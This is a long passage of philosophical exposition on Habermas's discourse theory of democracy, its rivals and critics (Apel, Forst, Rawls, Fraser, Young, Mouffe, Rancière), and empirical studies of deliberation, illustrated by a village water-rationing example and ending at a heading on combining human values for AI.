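*Towards a post-Levinasian understanding of responsibility* explains that Apel drew on Max Weber's contrast between an ethic of principle and an ethic of responsibility. The first requires people to do what is right and, in Weber's phrase, leave the consequences to God, while the second makes them answerable for the foreseeable results. Apel admitted that his ethics would be irresponsible if people always acted as though they already belonged to an ideal communication community. He asked how anyone can act both morally and responsibly where the state doesn't reliably protect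 people from violence or apply the law without corruption. In such conditions it may be unreasonable to demand moral conduct. He also thought that people can't make a fresh start and settle all their conflicts by discourse, because they have to begin from existing institutions and enmities.

If Ben steals water at night and has bribed the local judge, Anna would be foolish to tell him where she stores her reserve. Part B lets her act strategically, so she may hide the water, put a lock on the sluice, or threaten to stop helping with repairs. But Apel limits which strategies she may use. Angelo Cenci describes how Apel adds a principle of complementation to the principle of universalization. In a dissertation on Apel, Noronha explains that this brings a responsibility to preserve or change social conditions so that people can eventually expect one another to share responsibility. If Anna offers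 the judge a larger bribe than Ben's, she may save her harvest, but she makes it harder for the valley ever to have an honest court. Locking the sluice doesn't do this damage, and campaigning for a new judge would bring an honest court closer.

Apel deserves credit for facing this problem, since a theory that required Anna to keep reasoning with Ben while he took her water would be of little use to her. But under Part B, she has to decide when strategy is necessary. She may exaggerate Ben's dishonesty because she is angry with him, and revolutionaries have often justified lies and violence by promising conditions in which nobody would need them. Apel accepted that a person has to decide alone in some extreme situations, though he didn't want to build an ethics around them. Anna can guard against self-deception by discussing the lock with the other farmers. She can also ask whether Ben could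 accept it if he were willing to consider everyone's interests, but she has to imagine his answer.

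## Public justification in law and democracy

Habermas thinks that a morality based on discourse needs the support of law. If the valley had an honest court, for example, Anna could do without her lock. Even people who want to do what is right remain uncertain about what that is. The farmers may agree to take turns and still dispute whether a sick neighbour's turn passes to her tenant, and a judge can settle this before the crops die. People also lack motivation. Kędziora (2019), in *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice*, explains that Habermas regards morality as a form of cultural knowledge with only a weak power to move people, whereas law also organizes what they do. Fines give Anna some assurance that her neighbours won't water every night while she waits her turn. Some duties are also too big for individuals. Helping the victims of a distant famine,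 for example, takes agencies and budgets.

People can meet their legal duties even if they act only to avoid a fine. But in *Between Facts and Norms*, a short retrospect on his 1992 book of that name, Habermas (1999) argues that citizens must also be able to obey a law out of respect for it, which they can't do if only force backs it. He rejects two familiar accounts of what earns this respect. For legal positivists, valid law is whatever the authorities have properly enacted, but he thinks they can't explain why proper enactment should make a law legitimate. Natural law theorists derive legitimacy from a higher moral law. He thinks they overlook that law mainly marks out areas in which people may do as they like, while morality mainly concerns what they owe one another.

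### The principle of democracy

Habermas's own answer is the principle of democracy. A statute is legitimate only if all citizens could assent to it in a process of lawmaking that proceeds by discourse and that the law itself has set up. He gets this by applying (D), which since 1992 has covered legal as well as moral norms, to the form of modern law. The argument is hard to follow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy admits, but it seems to run roughly like this:

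1. By (D), a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse.
2. People who want to govern their life together by modern law need enforceable rules, addressed to individuals who hold rights.
3. They could all agree to such rules only if they granted one another equal liberties, equal membership and equal access to the courts.
4. Somebody has to decide what these rights amount to in practice, and people could all accept the answer only if they had an equal part in giving it.
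5. So a legitimate statute is one that citizens with these rights could all assent to in legally organized lawmaking.

The principle requires the agreement of citizens, not of everyone affected, as (D) does. If the valley's river flows into another country, the anglers there have no say in the statute, though they may lose their trout. Habermas can still protect them, because he also holds that legitimate laws must not contradict valid moral norms. But he insists that the democratic procedure is the only source of legitimacy, and according to the encyclopedia, these claims are difficult to reconcile. He replies that morality doesn't limit lawmaking from outside, since it enters through citizens' basic rights. That may be a good answer for people who hold those rights, but the anglers across the border don't hold them.

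### The system of rights

Habermas derives five kinds of rights from the same argument. He calls the first three "unsaturated placeholders" because a philosopher can say that citizens must grant one another these kinds of rights but has to leave the details to the citizens.

| Basic rights to | A question citizens still have to settle |
|---|---|
| The greatest possible measure of equal individual liberties | Does owning a field include owning the water under it? |
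| Membership in the legal community | How long must a seasonal worker live here before she can become a citizen? |
| Legal protection of one's rights | Who pays the lawyer when a poor farmer sues the water board? |
| Equal participation in making law | May people vote if they own land in the valley but live elsewhere? |
| Living conditions that people need in order to use their other rights | How much help should a family get after a failed harvest? |

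Habermas claims that private autonomy, the freedom to pursue one's own aims, and public autonomy, the power to make law together, presuppose each other. Liberals have traditionally put private liberties first, as a barrier against tyrannical majorities, while republicans have put self-government first. Citizens who want to govern themselves need law to organize elections and parliaments, and modern law requires persons who hold individual rights. Conversely, people can have equal private liberties only if they take part in deciding which cases are alike. In one of Habermas's examples, legislators assumed they knew what women needed and passed workplace protections that, in practice, made employers less willing to hire them.

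A wise monarch who granted every right in the table except the fourth would therefore still not give his subjects legitimate law. Boston Review's *Between Facts and Norms* places Habermas among those who call a regime democratic only if its people keep joint control over their basic law, however good that law is.

It is easier to accept that self-government needs some private liberty than that it needs as much as Habermas lists. According to the encyclopedia, Cohen (1999) objects in *Reflections on Habermas on Democracy* that (D) isn't a requirement of equal liberty, and that applying it to the form of law can't produce so rich a scheme of liberties. For example, suppose the farmers in the valley with the founder's charter set up courts and an elected council and protect free speech, but forbid everyone to work on the founder's birthday, sell land to outsiders or marry outside the faith.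 They all agree to this because they believe in the charter. They all hold the same legal rights, but their liberties fall well short of the greatest possible measure.

Defenders such as Kenneth Baynes and Christopher Zurn answer that Habermas means more by the form of law than courts and statutes. Modern law developed where people had lost their shared traditions, and it spares them from needing to agree about everything. On this reading, the charter farmers don't have modern law. That's a fair description, but the argument now assumes much of the liberty as a premise, and a critic can ask why the farmers ought to adopt modern law.

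### Forst's right to justification

Rainer Forst thinks the rights need a moral basis, and he offers one in *The Right to Justification*, published in German in 2007. On his account of moral claims, anyone who wants to bind others owes them reciprocal and general reasons. He infers that every person has a basic right to demand such reasons and to refuse to be bound without them. Other rights follow because nobody could justify withholding them. For instance, a council that took the vote away from families at the bottom of the channel could hardly give them a reason they would have to accept.

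Forst's right to justification explains, as Habermas's argument doesn't, why citizens owe one another equal rights. Habermas objects that every proposal of this kind puts a moral law above the democratic legislator, so that citizens merely copy into statutes what philosophers have already found. Forst can reply that citizens have no finished list of rights to copy, because they have to work out their other rights by exercising this one. But a slave owner can deny this right as easily as he can deny Benhabib's principle of respect. Forst accepts that nothing more basic supports the right, and that people simply recognize a responsibility to justify themselves to others when they see them as human beings. He therefore relies, as Kant did, on a "fact of reason", which Apel had hoped to replace with a proof.

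### One bill on two tracks

Bohman, in *Complexity, Pluralism, and the Constitutional State*, points out that Habermas embeds radical democratic principles in the institutions of constitutional democracy rather than defending direct participation. Commentators call this a two-track model. The first track is the informal public sphere, which long excluded workers and women. People argue there without a fixed agenda or the power to decide anything. The second track consists of parliaments and courts, which argue under legal rules and make binding decisions.

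Suppose three families at the bottom of the channel lose their harvest. A local newspaper prints photographs, a farmers' association finds the same problem in forty other valleys, and a bishop preaches about it. Citizens now have what Habermas calls influence, but not yet power, because no official is obliged to act on their concerns. A parliamentary committee then drafts a bill that requires farms on a shared channel to take turns drawing water during a drought, and provides for meters, inspectors, and a levy to pay for them. The committee members have to answer several kinds of question.

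| Question about the bill | Kind of argument | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| May the upper farms leave the lower ones dry? | Moral | A rule that everyone affected could accept |
| Should the country keep its small farming valleys alive? | Ethical | A shared view of what sort of country its citizens want |
| Do meters work better than timed gates? | Pragmatic | Evidence about cost and reliability |
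| Should the upper farms pay thirty euros a hectare or fifty? | Bargaining | A compromise reached on fair terms |

Habermas grants that compromises make up the core of politics, but he allows bargaining only where the parties' interests really conflict and no shared values decide the matter. Everyone must do better under the deal than without one, nobody may enjoy its benefits without contributing, and nobody may put in more than she gets out. The parties must also have an equal chance to press their interests, so Ben can't use the sluice as a threat. Whether the terms of bargaining are fair is itself a moral question, which the members have to settle by argument before they bargain. In practice, the upper farms may be able to afford a lobbyist when the lower ones can't. The upper farms also gain if the committee treats the levy as a matter for bargaining, since a poor family might reasonably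 think that its size belongs in the first row.

When parliament passes the bill, influence becomes communicative power. The inspectors who enforce the statute exercise administrative power. William Scheuerman doubts that communicative power can become administrative power in the way Habermas describes. In 1981 Habermas had called the state's administration a largely "norm-free" system, and he never explained which institutions allow citizens' reasons to steer it. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that public reasons steer political decisions at all. Habermas concedes that power actually circulates very differently from his picture, which he offers as an account of what citizens of a constitutional democracy take themselves to be doing. The picture also lets citizens identify where the process failed if, for example, the levy came from a private dinner between a minister and the upper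 farms.

### What a majority can decide

The bill becomes law by a vote, although Ruth has heard every argument and still thinks large families should get more water. To explain what the vote requires of her, Habermas draws on Julius Fröbel, a radical democrat who sat in the Frankfurt parliament of 1848. Fröbel held that people who lose a vote don't have to declare their opinion false. They only give up acting on it until they have persuaded enough of the others. On this view, a vote interrupts an argument because people have to act before the argument is over. Ruth has to follow the rota this summer, but she may campaign against it and may win next year.

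Habermas also thinks that a majority reached after open discussion has some claim to be reasonable. A result that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century gives this idea limited support. If each of eleven committee members has a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, it is right only about 25 percent of the time. Members who have discussed a bill for weeks, relying on the same briefing, no longer judge independently. Discussion has to make up for this by improving each person's judgement.

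Ruth can accept her defeat as temporary only if she has a real chance of reversing it. Opponents of nuclear power in West Germany objected that a later majority can't reverse a decision that leaves waste for thousands of years, and much the same is true of a vote to pump the groundwater dry. A minority may also lose every time. If the eleven upstream farms always vote together, the other nine can speak at every meeting and never change a result. Rights protect them from the worst decisions, and requiring more than a bare majority may help with irreversible ones, but neither gives a permanent minority a real chance of becoming the majority.

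The principle of democracy also requires more than a majority, since all citizens must be able to assent to the law. Habermas says that a good procedure supports only a presumption that its results are rationally acceptable. Thomas McCarthy thought even this too strong for disputes in which people's values differ deeply. The losing side may obey because they think the procedure fair, without expecting further discussion ever to change their minds. McCarthy's description seems truer of a vote on assisted dying, and the fairness of the procedure is no worse a reason to obey. But his account bases the law's legitimacy on the losers' assent to the procedure, rather than on their possible assent to the law, as Habermas does.

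### Rawls and the exchange of 1995

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) also asked what citizens who disagree about religion and the good life could accept as a basis for law. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined an original position, in which parties choose principles for society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or religion. The drought example shows how this works, although Rawls didn't intend it for a single rota. If the parties don't know where on the channel they farm and want above all to avoid the worst outcome, they choose turns, which give every group six units. They choose the rule that gives the groups nine, nine and five if they want the highest average. Rawls argued for caution, because the parties can't estimate their chances and have too much to lose.

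In *Political Liberalism* (Rawls 2005, first published in 1993), Rawls no longer expected citizens to share the philosophy behind these principles. He hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different general outlooks, or comprehensive doctrines, such as Catholics, Kantians and utilitarians, support the same political principles for their own reasons. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* explains why he thought a constitution may not require any of these doctrines. Every reasonable doctrine can't be reconciled with some other reasonable doctrine that a free and equal citizen holds, and power is legitimate only on terms that all such citizens can endorse. A political conception may avoid this problem if no reasonable doctrine conflicts with it. Public reason is the corresponding standard for argument. When citizens exercise political power over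 fundamental questions, they should sincerely believe that the reasons they would give as officials are sufficient and that others might reasonably accept them.

Habermas criticized Rawls's theory in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1995, in what he called a family quarrel, and Rawls replied in the same issue. Habermas thought that the original position lets a theorist decide in advance what the parties may know, whereas citizens should work out through argument which facts matter. He also thought that Rawls put liberal rights ahead of democracy, because citizens live under principles already settled in the theory rather than in their own debate. Rawls answered that the original position is only a device that citizens can use to examine their own convictions, and that they remain free to debate and amend their constitution.

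Habermas's most serious objection was that accepting principles does not justify them. If every large group in a country supports the same principles, they will probably be stable, but they may still be wrong. Rawls could exclude bad agreements by counting only reasonable doctrines, but if a doctrine is reasonable only when it already accepts fair terms of cooperation, the consensus adds little to the justification. Rawls replied that the political argument must first stand on its own, and that each citizen then fits its conclusion into their other beliefs. Forst (2017), in *Political Liberalism*, similarly reads the theory as a Kantian moral and political theory whose essentials have an independent basis that reasonable doctrines must share. Kędziora likewise thinks that Habermas was right to treat Rawls's conception of justice as a moral one. If they are correct, Rawls has justified his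 principles, but his justification relies on more moral philosophy than the word "political" suggests.

Rawls objected that Habermas's theory is itself a comprehensive doctrine, because it includes disputed accounts of meaning and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reply. Citizens may be unable to regard a constitution as legitimate if it rests on a religion they reject, but a theory about constitutions can use disputed philosophy without causing that problem. Rawls has a stronger objection to Habermas's claim that his theory is strictly procedural and more modest than Rawls's. Rawls answered that nobody can tell a fair procedure from an unfair one without substantive ideas about equality, or without looking at its results. The five kinds of rights support this objection, since they settle a good deal before citizens begin to deliberate.

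### Religious reasons and their translation

*Public Reason Revisited* accepts that people who want to decide fundamental political questions by what they see as the whole truth, religious or secular, will reject public reason. Rawls partly accommodated them in 1997 by allowing citizens to argue from their religion at any time, provided that they or their allies also give proper political reasons in due course. He thought Martin Luther King Jr. and the abolitionists could meet this condition. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff objected that many believers think their faith requires them to base all their decisions on it, including political ones, so they can't keep a second set of reasons for public use.

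In a 2005 essay, Habermas accepted this objection for ordinary citizens and moved the requirement to the border between his two tracks. In informal debate, the bishop may appeal to God's will without adding a secular reason. In parliaments, courts and ministries, only reasons in generally accessible language count, so someone has to translate his argument. Habermas wants secular citizens to help, because religious traditions may contain insights they have missed. His example is the belief that God made human beings in his own image, which became the idea that all human beings have equal dignity.

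That translation succeeded because people could accept equal dignity without the theology. Translation may not work as well for the opponent of assisted dying. If she believes that nobody may end a life because all life belongs to God, a sympathetic legislator could translate this into the claim that nobody can waive the worth of a human life. Anyone can understand that claim, but it leaves out the belief about God that gave her a reason to accept it.

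Cristina Lafont objected to what Habermas asks of secular citizens. If they have to treat religious contributions as possibly true, a convinced atheist can't openly say why he thinks they are false. She proposed that all citizens may offer the reasons they actually hold, but must also answer objections stated in terms that everyone can accept. A believer then needn't translate her reasons, but she has to answer the patient who says that the ban she supports denies him equal control over his own life. This is fairer to atheists and believers than making them stay silent or pretend. But generally acceptable reasons still take priority, and a believer who thinks that God has settled the matter won't see why they should.

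### Deferring to a few who deliberate well

Since most citizens have little time for such arguments, some democrats would like to hand more decisions to minipublics. These are groups of perhaps fifty to two hundred ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, who hear experts and discuss a question over several weekends. They usually end up better informed than voters. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues against giving minipublics the power to decide.

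Lafont first criticises the idea that a minipublic speaks for everyone because it mirrors the population. Its members mirror the population when they arrive, but the weekends of deliberation are meant to improve their opinions, and by the end they may think quite differently from the people outside. Nor can an outsider assume that she would have reached the same conclusion because the members are people like her, since minipublics disagree too. If sixty of a hundred members favour a law, she can't tell whether she would have been one of the sixty, and the members who share her values may all be among the forty. Lafont calls it blind deference when citizens have to obey people whose reasons they haven't examined and whom they can't remove from office. Citizens in that position can't see the law as their own and themselves as its authors, which the principle of democracy was meant to make possible.

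Advocates of minipublics reply that citizens defer to members of parliament all the time and seldom read the statutes they pass. Lafont answers that voters can dismiss a government, and that people who object to a law can challenge it in public or in court. This difference is real, but it matters less for a technical statute that no newspaper reports. On a practical level, she adds that a minipublic changes its participants' minds but not everyone else's, so a country that legislates this way may get laws that most of its people neither understand nor intend to follow.

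She would still use minipublics, but to provoke debate rather than end it. If thirty farmers chosen by lot concluded that the valley should ration its groundwater, they could publish their reasons, and Anna could use those reasons to challenge a majority that had never considered the matter. The others would have to answer her or change their minds. That would take longer than adopting the plan, and the groundwater would keep falling while they argued.

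## Power, exclusion and evidence from real deliberation

Anna can use the thirty farmers' reasons only if the others listen to her, and at most meetings people listen to some speakers more than others. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser objects that public discussion excludes people, or includes them without letting them take part as equals. Iris Marion Young (1949–2006), another American philosopher, thought it favours people who speak in a particular style. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe and the philosopher Jacques Rancière object to the aim of agreement because they think it hides conflict. Fraser and Young mostly want people to follow the rules of discourse more closely, whereas Mouffe denies that anyone could fully follow them.

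### Speaking as if everyone were equal

In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), Habermas described how private people in Britain, France and Germany began meeting in coffee houses and salons to discuss novels, and later the conduct of their governments. They claimed to ignore differences of rank in these discussions. Habermas acknowledged that nearly all of them were educated men with property, but he thought their ideal of open discussion was still worth having.

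Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, agrees that critics of democracy need the idea of a public sphere, but she doubts that people can keep inequalities out of a discussion by agreeing to ignore them. She draws on historians who found that the clubs and societies of the period prepared middle-class men to govern. Everyone may now legally take part in public discussion, yet she reports that men in university meetings interrupt women more than the reverse and speak for longer.

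Suppose Ben hires several of the downstream farmers in winter, and the chair announces that tonight everybody is simply a farmer. One woman wants to say that she can't oppose Ben openly because she needs the work, but the chair has just asked her to forget that. Fraser thinks such pretence usually helps the stronger side, and that people should discuss their inequalities openly. She remarks that this accords with the spirit of Habermas's later ethics, and it does, since the rules of discourse also forbid pressure from outside the discussion.

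Fraser goes beyond those rules, arguing that people can take part as equals only if society eliminates systematic relations of dominance, though it need not eliminate every difference in income. Habermas partly agrees, because his list of basic rights includes the living conditions people need to use their other rights. But if the farmers can't decide fairly until they are roughly equal, they can't fairly decide how to become equal either. It seems more useful to treat inequality as a reason to distrust particular results. The woman could then ask for a secret ballot, or ask Ben to promise her the winter's work before the meeting.

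Fraser also thinks that people with little power need places to talk among themselves, away from those they depend on. She calls these places subaltern counterpublics. American feminists, for example, had their own journals, bookshops and conferences, where they coined terms such as "date rape" and "sexual harassment". They eventually persuaded most people that domestic violence concerned everyone rather than only the couples involved. Fraser concludes that nobody may exclude a topic in advance as private. Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, similarly criticizes the idea that citizens must set aside their local loyalties and look only for what they have in common.

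Habermas accepted much of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he conceded that a society may have many overlapping publics and that he had neglected those of the lower classes. In 1992 he adopted Fraser's terms for his two tracks, calling the informal public sphere a weak public and parliament a strong one. According to *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017), deliberative democrats now generally accept Fraser's points about inequality and plural publics, and allow people to argue from self-interest within the limits of fairness.

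Class has received less attention. In *Habermas, democratic discourse, and class*, Herzog (2026) points out that Habermas wrote many of his books on democracy when West Germans thought of their country as a "levelled" middle-class society. She asks when anyone last saw a newspaper opinion piece by someone without a college education. She would like people to practise democracy at work, where they could learn to compromise and use that skill in politics.

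### Agreement that nobody recognizes as forced

The woman who needs winter work knows why she keeps quiet, but other people may not. In a 1970 essay, Habermas discussed systematically distorted communication, in which people deceive themselves as well as one another about what they are doing. He took the idea from psychoanalysis and later classified it, along with deliberate manipulation, as concealed strategic action. Suppose the families at the bottom of the channel have always said they are content with whatever water is left. The families and Ben all believe this, but the families learned to say it from parents who lost their water whenever they complained. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge, whom Fraser quotes, writes that subordinate groups are sometimes "heard to say 'yes' when what they have said is 'no.'"

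A critic can use this concept to challenge an agreement that nobody complains about. That makes it useful but also dangerous, because Anna could dismiss any agreement she disliked by calling it distorted. The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900–2002) objected that a social critic isn't in the position of a doctor whose patients have asked for treatment. Habermas answered that in a process of enlightenment there can be only participants, so the families themselves have to accept or reject the diagnosis. But if they are deceiving themselves, they may reject a correct one. A counterpublic offers a practical check. If the families met for a few months without Ben or Anna and still said they were content, Anna would have much less reason to suspect distortion.

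### Who sounds reasonable

*Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) explains that Young distinguished external exclusion, in which people are absent from a discussion, from internal exclusion, in which they attend and speak but the others give their words little weight. Suppose a woman from the bottom of the channel describes, in a shaking voice, how she carried buckets to her dying orchard at night, and the chair thanks her and asks whether anyone has a proposal. Ben's calm presentation about crop yields then sounds more rational, though it serves his interests as much as her account serves hers. Young thought that calm speech often disguises self-interest, and that people who distrust emotional speech mostly distrust speakers who already have little power.

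Young therefore wanted greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to have a place in public discussion. She used "greeting" to mean explicitly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade. Speakers use rhetoric to address a particular audience's needs and feelings, and they tell stories to show what a situation is like for someone in their position. *Elements of communicative democracy*, from Internet: Knowledge and Community, quotes her as saying that these forms "supplement argument", so she isn't proposing to replace it.

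Habermas can accept nearly all of this. The rules of discourse already allow people to express wishes and needs, and they don't prescribe a tone of voice. The woman's story also gives the others information they need to apply (U). But a story about one farm can't show which rule is fair, because Ben may have an equally moving story about how his grandparents dug the channel. The farmers still have to compare how each rule would affect everybody. Young's criticism is strongest against people who mistake fluency for good reasons, and anyone who takes the rules of discourse seriously should share her criticism of them.

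In a 1987 essay on the dispute between Kohlberg and Gilligan, Seyla Benhabib contrasted the concrete other, a person with her own history, with the "generalized other", a person considered only as having the same rights and duties as anybody else. She argued that people who know nothing particular about others can't judge whether two cases are alike. For example, two farmers may have equally long turns at the gate, but their situations differ if one is eighty and can't work at night. Benhabib concluded that people need actual conversations in which others can explain such differences themselves. This is a more serious objection to Rawls's veil of ignorance than to Habermas, who demands real dialogue and leaves many particulars to discourses of application.

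Gaon (1998), in *Pluralizing Universal "Man"*, sees a deeper problem for Habermas. She argues that he has to assume speakers can step back from the way of life that formed them, because otherwise his moral norms would merely express one culture's idea of the good. Benhabib would soften the line between justice and the good life, but Gaon replies that Habermas can't do this and still claim that moral norms hold unconditionally. But Habermas may need less detachment than Gaon supposes. A farmer can question whether her family's history gives her a right to the water while still caring about that history and relying on her other convictions.

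### Whether the aim of agreement hides conflict

Habermas regards bias and lack of time as practical obstacles to a consensus that includes everyone. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, calls the obstacles "ontological", meaning that such a consensus is impossible in principle. She draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, and her argument is roughly this:

1. People can follow a procedure for discussion only if they already agree in many of their judgements.
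2. They agree in these judgements because they share a form of life, which they learn by taking part in common practices.
3. Every form of life involves particular values, so no procedure is neutral.
4. If people removed everything particular from a discussion, they would remove what makes discussion possible.

Habermas could accept the first two steps, which resemble his own account of the lifeworld. The argument also partly supports Rawls's objection that nobody can define a fair procedure without substantive ideas about equality. But it doesn't show that the farmers lose anything they need for discussion by keeping Ben's threats out of the meeting. They need a shared language and some shared habits, and they can have both without his threats.

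Mouffe's political worry is more persuasive. If nineteen farmers say that reason requires their rota, Ruth, who still objects, seems unreasonable and not merely outvoted. Mouffe accepts that every society must limit the conflicts it tolerates, but she wants people to admit that setting those limits is a political choice. Under her alternative, agonistic pluralism, opponents treat one another as adversaries with a right to fight for their views, not as enemies to destroy. In *Agonistics* (2013) she writes that people must give up the search for a consensus that excludes no one. Habermas can reply that Ruth may keep campaigning, since he thinks a vote only interrupts the argument. But he holds that moral questions have a single right answer, and Mouffe thinks this belief leads people to close debates too early.

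Mouffe needs to distinguish adversaries from enemies, and she says that adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. If someone asks why he should respect that commitment, she can either say that it is simply how people here live or give him reasons. If she gives reasons, she is using the kind of argument that she says has no special authority. Engelken-Jorge argues in a 2010 article in Spanish that Mouffe's criticism of Habermas rests on a mistaken concept of reason. Mouffe is probably right that institutions and shared passions make people loyal to democracy more often than arguments do, and Habermas himself wrote that a universal morality depends on ways of life that meet it halfway. But explaining why people support democracy does not show whether they are right to support it.

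In *Disagreement* (1995), Rancière asks who counts as a speaker. His main example is the revolt of the plebeians in ancient Rome, who withdrew to the Aventine hill. In the version he retells, the patricians saw no point in talking to the plebeians because they heard their speech only as noise. Similarly, the valley's seasonal pickers have never belonged to the farmers' meeting, and when they come in shouting about their drinking water, the secretary records a disturbance rather than a complaint. Rancière thinks politics begins when such people act as speakers although the existing order gives them no place. He objects that Habermas assumes the people in a discussion already recognize one another as speakers.

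Yet Rancière's argument for equality resembles Habermas's. Rancière argues that a servant can obey an order only if he understands both the order and that he must obey it, so the master already relies on the servant to understand speech as he does. The pickers could say the same to the farmers, who give them orders all summer. Habermas's rule that anyone able to speak may join in includes the pickers, so Rancière doesn't have to reject it. He can say that the rule is of little use to them until the farmers hear their shouting as a claim, and that the pickers may have to stop work before that happens.

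### Scoring a debate

Researchers can find out how closely a discussion meets the conditions that arguers presuppose, and what happens when it meets them more closely. No experiment can show that people ought to let one another speak, because that norm could be valid even if every meeting violated it. The empirical findings still matter to Habermas's theory of democracy, because he presumes that the results of a good procedure are reasonable. They also matter to Lafont, who treats agreement as evidence and so needs to know how good that evidence is.

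In 2003 the political scientists Marco Steenbergen, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Jürg Steiner published the Discourse Quality Index, which they based on Habermas's discourse ethics. Coders read a parliamentary debate speech by speech, pick out each demand, and score how the speaker makes it.

| What coders score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Someone interrupts the speaker | The speaker can finish |
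| Level of justification | She gives no reason for her demand | She gives several fully explained reasons |
| Content of justification | She appeals to her own group's interest | She appeals to the common good |
| Respect | She disparages other groups or ignores counterarguments | She speaks well of them and takes counterarguments seriously |
| Constructive politics | She insists on her position | She proposes a compromise |

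Sincerity is one of Habermas's three validity claims, but the coders don't score it because they can't reliably judge it from a transcript. They also can't score people who never speak, so a debate among five confident men can get a high score even if the other people in the room are afraid of them. Speakers score lower on the content scale when they appeal to their own group's interest, although Fraser and Young thought people should be free to do so.

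Spörndli later studied the committee that reconciles bills between Germany's two parliamentary chambers. He found that better debates more often ended in unanimous decisions, but he found no evidence that they led to decisions more favourable to disadvantaged people. The link with unanimity is hard to interpret, since politicians may be more respectful when they already nearly agree.

### Who talks, and for how long

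In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) measured talking time by recording each person on a separate audio track. They recruited 470 people at two sites in the United States and formed 94 groups of five. They randomly varied how many women each group contained and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the most just way to redistribute money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. The groups talked for about 25 minutes on average. An equal share of the talking time would have been 20 percent per person.

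| Women in the group | Majority rule: average man | Majority rule: average woman | Unanimity: average man | Unanimity: average woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Men spoke significantly more in five of the eight kinds of mixed group. Under majority rule, a lone woman had only 13 percent of the conversation, and women reached equality only when there were four of them. Under unanimity, the gap was smallest with one woman and largest with one man. The researchers think that groups which need everyone's vote try harder to include whoever is in the minority, so a lone woman speaks for close to an equal share of the time and a lone man for far more than an equal share. They conclude that inequality disappears when a group with few women decides by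 unanimity. This is too strong, because a real gap can easily go undetected with only six to ten groups of each kind. The overall pattern, that additional women narrow the gap under majority rule but not under unanimity, is better supported. It remained when the researchers controlled for participants' prior views on redistribution.

Talking time mattered because participants tended to name talkative members as the most influential. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, add that in groups with few women that decided by majority rule, interruptions tended to go against the women, and both the women and others came to see them as less influential.

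These women had the same formal right to speak as the men, so the experiment supports Fraser's view that formal inclusion isn't enough. It also suggests that groups can reduce the problem by changing how they decide, though a unanimity rule would let Ben veto any change to his custom. All the participants were white, and SSRC's *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups* says that other social inequalities still need study.

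### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

Karpowitz and colleagues also found that women talked longer in groups without men, which gives some support to Fraser's case for counterpublics. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has studied a danger of such separate discussions, called group polarization. When like-minded people talk together, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of their original view.

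In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people in Colorado, mostly in groups of six. Each group was made up of either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs. They discussed a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. In anonymous answers afterwards, the liberals were generally more liberal than before and the conservatives more conservative, and the members of each group differed less from one another. Sunstein thinks this happens partly because people in such groups hear many new arguments for their own side and few against it, and partly because they want the others to think well of them. A group can polarize this way without breaking any rule of discourse, because its members may all be free to object but not want to. Fraser admits that some counterpublics are undemocratic, and she expects them to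 address wider publics eventually, which would expose their members to objections.

America in One Room, a deliberative poll that the political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues held in September 2019, produced nearly the opposite result. Just over 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the electorate, spent a long weekend near Dallas. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in mixed groups with trained moderators, and questioned experts about immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group stayed at home and answered the same survey questions. Among the Republicans who attended, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 to about 40 percent. Among the Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from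 about 60 to about 20 percent. Members of both parties also felt more warmly towards the other side afterwards.

The weekend differed from the Colorado experiment in its mixed groups, moderators, briefing papers and length, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the exchange of reasons. It is also unclear whether the participants' new opinions were better. If a weekend of discussion in 1850 had brought the views of slave owners and abolitionists closer together, researchers could have recorded a large fall in polarization, but they would have needed a moral argument to say whether the abolitionists were right to change their minds.

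### Scoring 64,223 comments

Human coders can read only a small fraction of public debate. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Frey, Puschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models and used one to score 64,223 German comments about climate change on X. The researchers measured rationality and civility, which they trace to Habermas and call Type I qualities. They also measured Type II qualities, such as emotion and storytelling, which are among the forms of speech Young defended. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational and constructive, and appealed to the common good. Other users joked more and were more often uncivil, but engaged more with one another.

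Judged only on civility and reasons, the public speakers came closer to Habermas's ideal, but discourse also requires people to answer one another. Two angry users who respond to each other's objections are taking part in discourse to some extent, while a politician who posts a polished statement and ignores the replies is not. The researchers report that language models can reliably detect even the subtler Type II qualities, and they suggest using the models' scores to decide where people should reply to abusive posts. These scores cover only posted comments, so they can't show how many people have stopped posting because of the abuse.

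## Combining human values for AI by counting preferences or by giving reasons

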